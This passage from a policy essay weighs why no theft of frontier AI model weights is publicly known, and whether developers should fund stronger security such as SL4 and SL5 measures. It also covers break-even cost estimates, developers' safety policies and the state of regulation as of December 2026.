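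| Use of the stolen model | Scale needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a rival's model can do | Small | A team can run a set of tests over days or weeks |
| Attacking a few chosen targets | Small | The work is limited to those targets' software |
| Getting help with a weapon | Small | A few people ask the questions |
| Speeding up AI research | Large | Many copies must work at once, and experiments need chips too |
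| Monitoring a whole population | Large | The model must process a constant flow of messages or images |
| Selling access to the public | Very large | Millions of customers expect quick answers |

At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000. Current frontier models may cost more to run, but even at ten times that price, a spy service could afford to generate a great deal of text. The need for chips has therefore never been a good reason to expect that nobody would steal a model for small-scale use.

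A lack of computing power is a better explanation for large models than for small ones. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Even if that figure is far too high, a thief with Anthropic's weights but only a fraction of its chips would get much less research out of the model than Anthropic does.

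Countries and gangs with no good model of their own would gain the most from stealing one, but they may not have tried, partly because few of them have enough chips to run it at scale. Chinese developers have far more chips, but they have less to gain because their own models are only a few months behind the frontier. They can also improve those models by distillation, which, as CNAS points out, uses American companies' computers to produce the training data and leaves their own free for other work.

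Zhang's taxonomy of attackers treats money, infrastructure and time as separate attributes. This distinction matters because a rich criminal group may have no data center to run a stolen model, and a state that has one may already need all of it. The best Chinese developers would have a stronger reason to use their chips to run a stolen model if they obtained many more chips, or if that model could speed up research much more than their own models could.

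### Retaliation and waiting

A state that could steal a model might hold back because it expects to be punished if anyone finds out. Banerjee thinks a country would suffer diplomatically if the world learned that it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. A developer could also prove that a model was its own, for instance by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the thief published the model or sold access to it, the developer could enter the phrase and check the response.

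That would deter a thief who wants to use the model openly, but it would do little to deter a spy service that runs the model on its own closed network, where the developer can't prompt it. Fear of exposure therefore explains why no government has released a stolen model, but not why none would take one quietly.

The threatened punishment is also vague. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government has never said how it would respond to the theft of weights, so foreign governments may reasonably decide the risk is acceptable. American officials can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but find it harder to produce proof they can make public. The paper proposes a declared policy, backed by responses such as sanctions. It also warns that naming AI models as strategic assets could advertise their value and weakness to the people the policy is meant to deter.

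A spy service might instead already have access and be waiting to use it. Banerjee suggests that attackers may get only "one chance," because companies would strengthen their security after a theft. If so, it makes sense to wait for a more valuable model. But Banerjee also wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances, since security is hard.

A service that waits for a later model risks losing its access, because the company may find the intruders first. If the chance of that is 5 percent a month, the service has a 74 percent chance of still having access after six months, so waiting is worthwhile only if the later model is worth at least 1.36 times as much as the present one. If the monthly chance is 15 percent, the later model must be worth about 2.7 times as much. This ignores whatever the service could have done with the earlier model in the meantime. It also assumes that copying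 a model would end the access. A service that could copy one model unnoticed and come back for the next would have no reason to wait.

The faster AI progresses, the more a thief gains by waiting, because the model available in six months will be a bigger improvement on today's. At some point, though, a stolen model could speed up the thief's own research so much that stealing it right away would be better than waiting. Several intelligence services might reach that conclusion at about the same time, perhaps after a developer announced a striking new internal model. Thefts would then come in a cluster after years of none, which an estimate that assumed a steady rate would not have predicted.

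If states are waiting, companies should sometimes find intruders who have been in their networks for a long time and taken little. The hackers who broke into F5 behaved like this for more than a year before they took its source code. No AI developer has publicly described such a case, but a developer that found one might not disclose it, and quiet intruders could also be spies who wanted something else. We can't tell from public evidence whether waiting is part of the reason no theft of a frontier model is known.

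### Which explanations still hold

The explanations can all be true at once, because each applies to some thieves more than others. A criminal may be unable to break in, a Chinese developer may see no need to steal a model, and a spy service may be waiting for a better one.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right | What changed in 2026 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
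| Weights of released models add little | Thieves use free models or buy access instead | Free models stayed a few months behind | Still holding |
| Weights of restricted and internal models add little | Thieves ignore these models too | Developers withheld stronger models, and AI sped up research at Anthropic | Weakening |
| Developers are too hard to break into | Failed attempts, with successes at weaker companies | AI made attacks cheaper, while some developers improved their defenses | Weakening for less capable attackers; unknown for leading states |
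| The file is too large to copy unnoticed | Intruders get in but are caught while copying | Models grew, but research cast doubt on how much size protects them | Unknown |
| Thieves lack the chips for large uses | Thefts only for uses that need few chips | More computing brought developers more benefit from their models | Still holding |
| Thieves lack the chips for small uses | No thefts even for testing or a single attack | Little, since a small number of chips was already enough | Never a strong explanation |
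| States fear the response | No open use of stolen models | The US government still had no declared response to weight theft | Unknown |
| States are waiting for a better model | Long, quiet intrusions with little taken | Faster progress raised the value of later models | Unknown |

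## Does the case for securing frontier models need a precedent?

A company can decide whether to buy more security without knowing whether anyone has ever stolen a frontier model. It needs rough estimates of four things:

- *C*, the yearly cost of the extra security
- *p*, the yearly chance of a theft without it
- *s*, the share of that chance that the security removes
- *L*, the loss if a theft happens

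The security prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L* each year, so it pays for itself if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

A past theft would improve the estimates of *p* and *L*, but the company has to make them anyway. If it spends nothing until someone confirms a first theft, it is treating *p* as close to zero, and the absence of confirmed thefts doesn't justify an estimate that low.

### The break-even chance

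Suppose that extra security costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of theft, and that a theft would cost $10 billion. The break-even chance is then

*p* = *C* / (*s* × *L*) = $200 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 4 percent a year

The security is worth buying if the company expects theft of the model more often than about once every 25 years. All three inputs are illustrative.

AI companies' record is too short to show whether the true rate is above or below 4 percent. Five leading developers would have to go 15 years without a theft to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 4 percent, even assuming the public would learn of any theft.

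The closest comparison from outside the industry is known thefts of source code from large technology companies, which happen at a rate of about 5 percent a year for each company. The chance of theft for weights could be higher or lower. At 5 percent, the company in the example would spend $200 million to prevent $250 million of expected losses a year, which makes the spending worthwhile, but only modestly so.

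A leading developer could easily afford a security budget of $200 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October, before its share sale, and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The security budget would be about 0.15 percent of the cash.

### Whose losses count

The result depends most on *L*, and *L* depends on whose losses the company includes. If a spy service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might lose few customers. Most of the harm would fall on the people whose computers the service used the model to attack.

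Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives this as one of two reasons why companies will underinvest in security. His example is a foreign adversary that plants hidden weaknesses in an AI system to exploit in a war. The company's profits don't suffer until the war comes. His other reason is competition, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

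The table keeps the cost at $200 million and *s* at 0.5, and changes only the loss.

| What the loss includes | Illustrative loss | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own losses from a quiet theft | $1 billion | 40% |
| The company's own losses from a theft that costs it many customers | $10 billion | 4% |
| Harm to the public, such as a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster | $100 billion | 0.4% |

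A company that considers only its own finances could therefore reject security that would be an excellent investment for society. This is a good argument for regulation or public funding, whether or not anyone has already stolen a model.

But a large enough *L* can justify almost any spending, so a skeptic should ask for evidence about *L* as well as *p*. *L* should include only the harm that the thief could not have done with a free model or a subscription. NotPetya caused an estimated loss of more than $10 billion, so stolen digital tools can do damage on that scale. No comparable case supports the figure of $100 billion, which rests on forecasts of what future models could do.

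### What it costs to wait for a first case

A company that spends too much on security can cut the budget the next year, but it can't get its weights back once it loses them, as Meta found with LLaMA. The stolen model will become outdated, but any attack the thief carries out with it in the meantime can't be undone.

Waiting for a public precedent probably also means waiting through more than one theft. If the public learns of one theft in five, on average five will have happened by the time the first becomes known. At $10 billion each, they would cost $50 billion. If the public learns of half, the average is two thefts, which would cost $20 billion. These totals may be too high if later thieves take much the same model as earlier ones, since a second copy may do less additional harm.

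The company would then still have to build its defenses. If that took three years and the yearly chance of theft stayed at 4 percent, the chance of another theft before the work was finished would be about 11 percent. A known theft would also suggest that the true yearly chance was higher than 4 percent.

Some security spending is irreversible too. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a government that built them for a threat that never came could not get most of the money back. So irreversibility is a strong argument for measures that a company can later relax, but a weaker one for building SL5 data centers now.

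### Years of preparation

The most detailed plan for the highest level of defense is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft that concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose working groups include security engineers from frontier developers.

The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves," isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave sits in a single building, and a physical limit on its connections prevents anyone from sending out a file as large as the weights, even if other defenses fail. Staff must use encrypted drives for larger transfers. Only approved, signed programs can run inside. Two cleared people must be present at all times, and the protected areas normally have no windows.

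A company can't add all this quickly. Thiergart and colleagues write that a company must plan the buildings, hardware and staff vetting years in advance. The AI chips on sale lack some of the protections the draft requires, and new security features take years to develop. A company that wants them has to approach the chipmaker while the chip is still being designed.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. The draft treats a developer close to automating AI research as its main user, because that developer's models would be most valuable to a foreign state.

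Nevo proposes a similar approach, which he calls creating "optionality." Governments and companies would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, so the preparation would not slow AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise organizations that may eventually need the top levels to start planning now for the measures that take longest to put in place. Preparing is much less of a burden than working under SL5 every day, so it can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a top-priority state operation is unlikely.

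The draft is far from a complete set of instructions. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks. They also don't know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state. If the links can't, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites.

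### Quantum-resistant encryption

Governments have prepared for an attack before anyone could carry it out. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break widely used kinds of encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. No quantum computer at the time was close to breaking the old encryption, but the US government had already set 2035 as its target for moving most of its systems off it.

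The reasons for switching early to encryption designed to resist quantum computers resemble those for protecting weights. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they have a quantum computer, so switching late doesn't protect messages they have already recorded. Replacing the encryption in millions of devices also takes many years.

The comparison is imperfect. Shor proved mathematically that the attack would work on a large enough machine, while nobody can prove that a thief would get terabytes out of a well-monitored company. On the other hand, stealing weights doesn't require a new kind of computer, and thieves have already used most of the necessary methods elsewhere. The encryption example also can't justify the burden of SL5, because most people will never notice that their encryption has changed, while SL5 would have engineers working in a windowless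 building with no internet connection.

Anthropic has recently acted without a precedent as well. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted it. This is probably the delay mentioned in the company's prospectus. Amodei might extend the delay if the company hasn't made satisfactory progress on safety and security by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

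### Which level the evidence supports

The break-even calculation applies separately to each step up in security, because each step is meant to stop a different kind of attacker. The evidence about those attackers varies in quality.

| Level | Evidence from AI companies | Evidence from elsewhere | How well the record supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2, against opportunistic professionals | The theft from NovelAI and the 2023 break-in at OpenAI | Routine break-ins at businesses of all kinds | Directly |
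| SL3, against criminal groups and insiders | Linwei Ding at Google, the Fireworks AI intrusions, the contractor route to Mythos | Lapsus$, and the engineer who took AMSC's turbine software | Directly |
| SL4, against standard state operations | Experts' statements that states are targeting American AI | Operation Aurora, SolarWinds and F5 | By a fairly close analogy |
| SL5, against top-priority state operations | No public case | The loss of the NSA's tools, if a foreign state took them | By a loose analogy |

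"Directly" means that such attackers have already taken valuable things from AI companies or reached their models, though not a frontier model's weights. A developer that protects only its own servers would also miss routes that attackers have already used, as in the supplier breaches at Fireworks and Mistral. At the third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include insider-threat programs and supplier checks to protect algorithmic insights.

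The case for SL4 also assumes that the states that stole code and emails from technology companies would want weights too, and that the methods that worked for code would work for a much larger and more closely guarded file. The first assumption is easy to believe, but nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can check the second.

SL5 makes sense only if a leading state would make a company's weights one of its top few targets. No public evidence shows that any state has done so. The case for SL5 depends on how valuable models will become, especially if they can automate AI research.

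The cost also rises steeply at SL5. Suppose a company's share of a special facility came to $30 billion, or $3 billion a year over ten years, ignoring running costs, and the facility halved the chance of theft. It would break even if the annual chance of theft without it were 60 percent for a loss of $10 billion, or 6 percent for a loss of $100 billion. A company that counted only its own losses would be unlikely to pay for this, but a government worried about national security might.

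*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It recommends SL3 for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. It adds that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would be pressing the company to move fast.

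### Slower research

The most practical objection to heavy security is that it slows the company down. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than competitors' and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes.

The cost of a delay can exceed a security budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If having the next model six weeks later reduced six-week revenue by 5 percent, which is only a guess, the delay would cost nearly $390 million. That is almost twice the yearly cost in the example, though part of the delay is for alignment work.

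In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed reasons why AI companies can't simply copy the methods of intelligence agencies. Splitting information among small groups, as the agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Government security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Few top engineers want to move to a data center in the desert. Thiergart also thought it an open question whether a company could serve customers at all from an SL5 system.

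Anthropic is trying to measure some of these costs. In May 2026, the company wrote that it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to its safety roadmap, by October 19 it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running work in it to see how much productivity would fall. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. A figure for the lost productivity would be the best available evidence on *C*, but the October update doesn't include one.

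The objection is much weaker for the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels for protecting insights impose a minimal burden and that the third is probably compatible with a normal company. They expect major changes to daily work only at the fourth and fifth. The objection is strongest at those two levels, where the evidence about attackers is also weakest because it relies on analogy instead of direct cases.

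A company can reduce the burden by applying such strict protection to only some of its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos breach in April 2026, proposes starting with internal models that are more dangerous than anything the company sells. These include versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. Far fewer people use them than a public model, so strict controls would disrupt less work.

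Rules that apply to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. Amodei has called for a law that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would not help against developers in other countries, and Anthropic would benefit from slowing its rivals along with itself.

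### Spending on the harm instead

Some of the money might do more good if governments and companies spent it on making a theft less harmful. They could fix software flaws faster, for example, or improve the detection of new diseases. These measures reduce *L* instead of *p*. They also protect against people who misuse free models and countries that develop their own equally capable models.

The two kinds of spending partly replace each other. With a 5 percent annual chance of theft and a $10 billion loss, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and halving the chance saves $250 million. If another program has already halved the harm, halving the chance saves only $125 million, and the break-even chance in the original example rises from 4 to 8 percent. A developer's security budget should therefore depend partly on how well prepared everyone else is.

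But the measures that limit harm take time to work, and protecting the weights helps provide that time. If an attacker had stolen Mythos in its first week, the companies with early access would have lost their head start in strengthening their defenses. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo on US policy by Rosen and Covino, recommends spending on both protecting the weights and limiting harm. It notes that restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only if they also share information quickly enough to fix the flaws the model finds.

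### Free models

For the most part, a company gains little by guarding a model already on sale if anyone can download an equally good one a few months later. Suppose the $10 billion estimate assumed a year of misuse, but free models provide the same abilities after four months. The theft then causes only about a third of the harm, and the break-even chance rises to 12 percent.

The objection is weaker for a restricted or internal model, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. It also assumes that theft is the only danger. Thiergart argues that security would still matter if Chinese developers caught up, because rivals with equally good models would have more reason to sabotage each other. If AI were rapidly speeding up its own development, a developer that lost even a few weeks to sabotage might never regain its position. Many of the measures that protect the weights from theft also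 help prevent sabotage.

Anthropic's 2026 statement on open-weight models argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. A state could use a stolen model in the same way, and its targets would not know what it had just because free models existed.

### Stopping a top state

Many security professionals, including some of RAND's experts, doubt that any company can keep a file it uses every day from a leading state that badly wants it. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could defend frontier AI against an operation by such a state while still allowing the AI to be fully used.

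An imperfect defense can be worth buying if it reduces the chance of theft enough. If $200 million of extra security cut that chance by only a tenth, the break-even chance would be 20 percent a year with a $10 billion loss and 2 percent with a $100 billion loss. So people who think *s* is low can still support the spending if they think the public harm would be large.

On RAND's definitions, leading states can carry out far more ordinary operations than top-priority ones. A company that can stop ordinary operations forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations and leave some other target alone. Thiergart conceded that SL5 would be very hard to reach but was sure companies could at least make attacks much more expensive.

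A determined state might respond to better security for model weights by stealing algorithmic insights instead, which are harder to protect. The security would then prevent less harm than its effect on weight theft suggests.

### Who controls a protected model

Strong security also increases the power of people with legitimate access. If only a few executives and officials had access to a very capable model, they might use it to gain power over everyone else, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

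Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses part of this problem by recommending that models that could automate the work of top research teams have controls that prevent even the company's chief executive from getting around the rules on use. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. The SL5 draft would require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, which would restrain one rogue executive as well as one dishonest engineer.

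Neither measure would stop a company's leaders if they acted together, or a government that owned the data center. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the most secure data centers and run them in partnership with companies. That might be the only way to protect against a top state, but it would give the government more control over the most capable models.

Security can also hide a company from legitimate scrutiny. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Ortutay reports that Amodei proposes having independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access." Each evaluator would be another insider who could leak secrets, but evaluators can test a model and read internal records without being able to copy its weights.

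The concern about power is a good reason to put limits on the people who control a protected model, but the model should still be hard to steal, because a criminal group or foreign spy service that stole it would be less accountable than the company.

### What developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies on severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most such policies remain voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026.

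Anthropic no longer promises to pause development if it can't put the required protections in place before its models reach the next level of capability. It replaced the policy that contained this promise on February 24, 2026, arguing that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The version in force since July 8, 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate top-level research, or at least double the pace of AI progress. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that the company is at or near the second threshold. But Anthropic commits to SL4 only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

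For now, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which are supposed to stop most attackers from stealing weights. An earlier version of the policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covered criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state campaigns, but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In its October 2026 roadmap, the company aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of further security improvements by July 1, 2027.

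OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached or is likely to reach its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing. In 2025, Nevo criticized OpenAI for naming no concrete security standard and Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind has since revised its policy.

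### How secure the companies are

Nobody has published an independent audit that grades a leading developer on RAND's scale. The estimates in the table are judgments by people who work on AI security or policy.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower |
| 2026, after the Mythos breach | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | About SL3, with some SL4 measures |
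| 2026, after the Mythos announcement | Rosen and Covino | Most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals |

The two 2026 estimates don't fully agree. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminal groups, so Rosen and Covino either mean exceptionally capable criminals or think some companies are below SL3. All three estimates imply that leading developers could not reliably stop a standard state operation. If the estimates are right, companies have not yet fully met the security levels that the record supports most directly, and few if any have reached SL4.

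### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. Each company chooses its own level of protection, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework. That is a small fraction of what serious security costs.

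The federal government has mostly offered advice. In August 2026, NIST published a draft on protecting AI data centers, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes as a threat analysis with basic recommendations. Earlier that year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that the government would force companies to act.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for stricter federal rules that would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Unlike SB 53, the proposal would cover a theft by a spy service that injured nobody.
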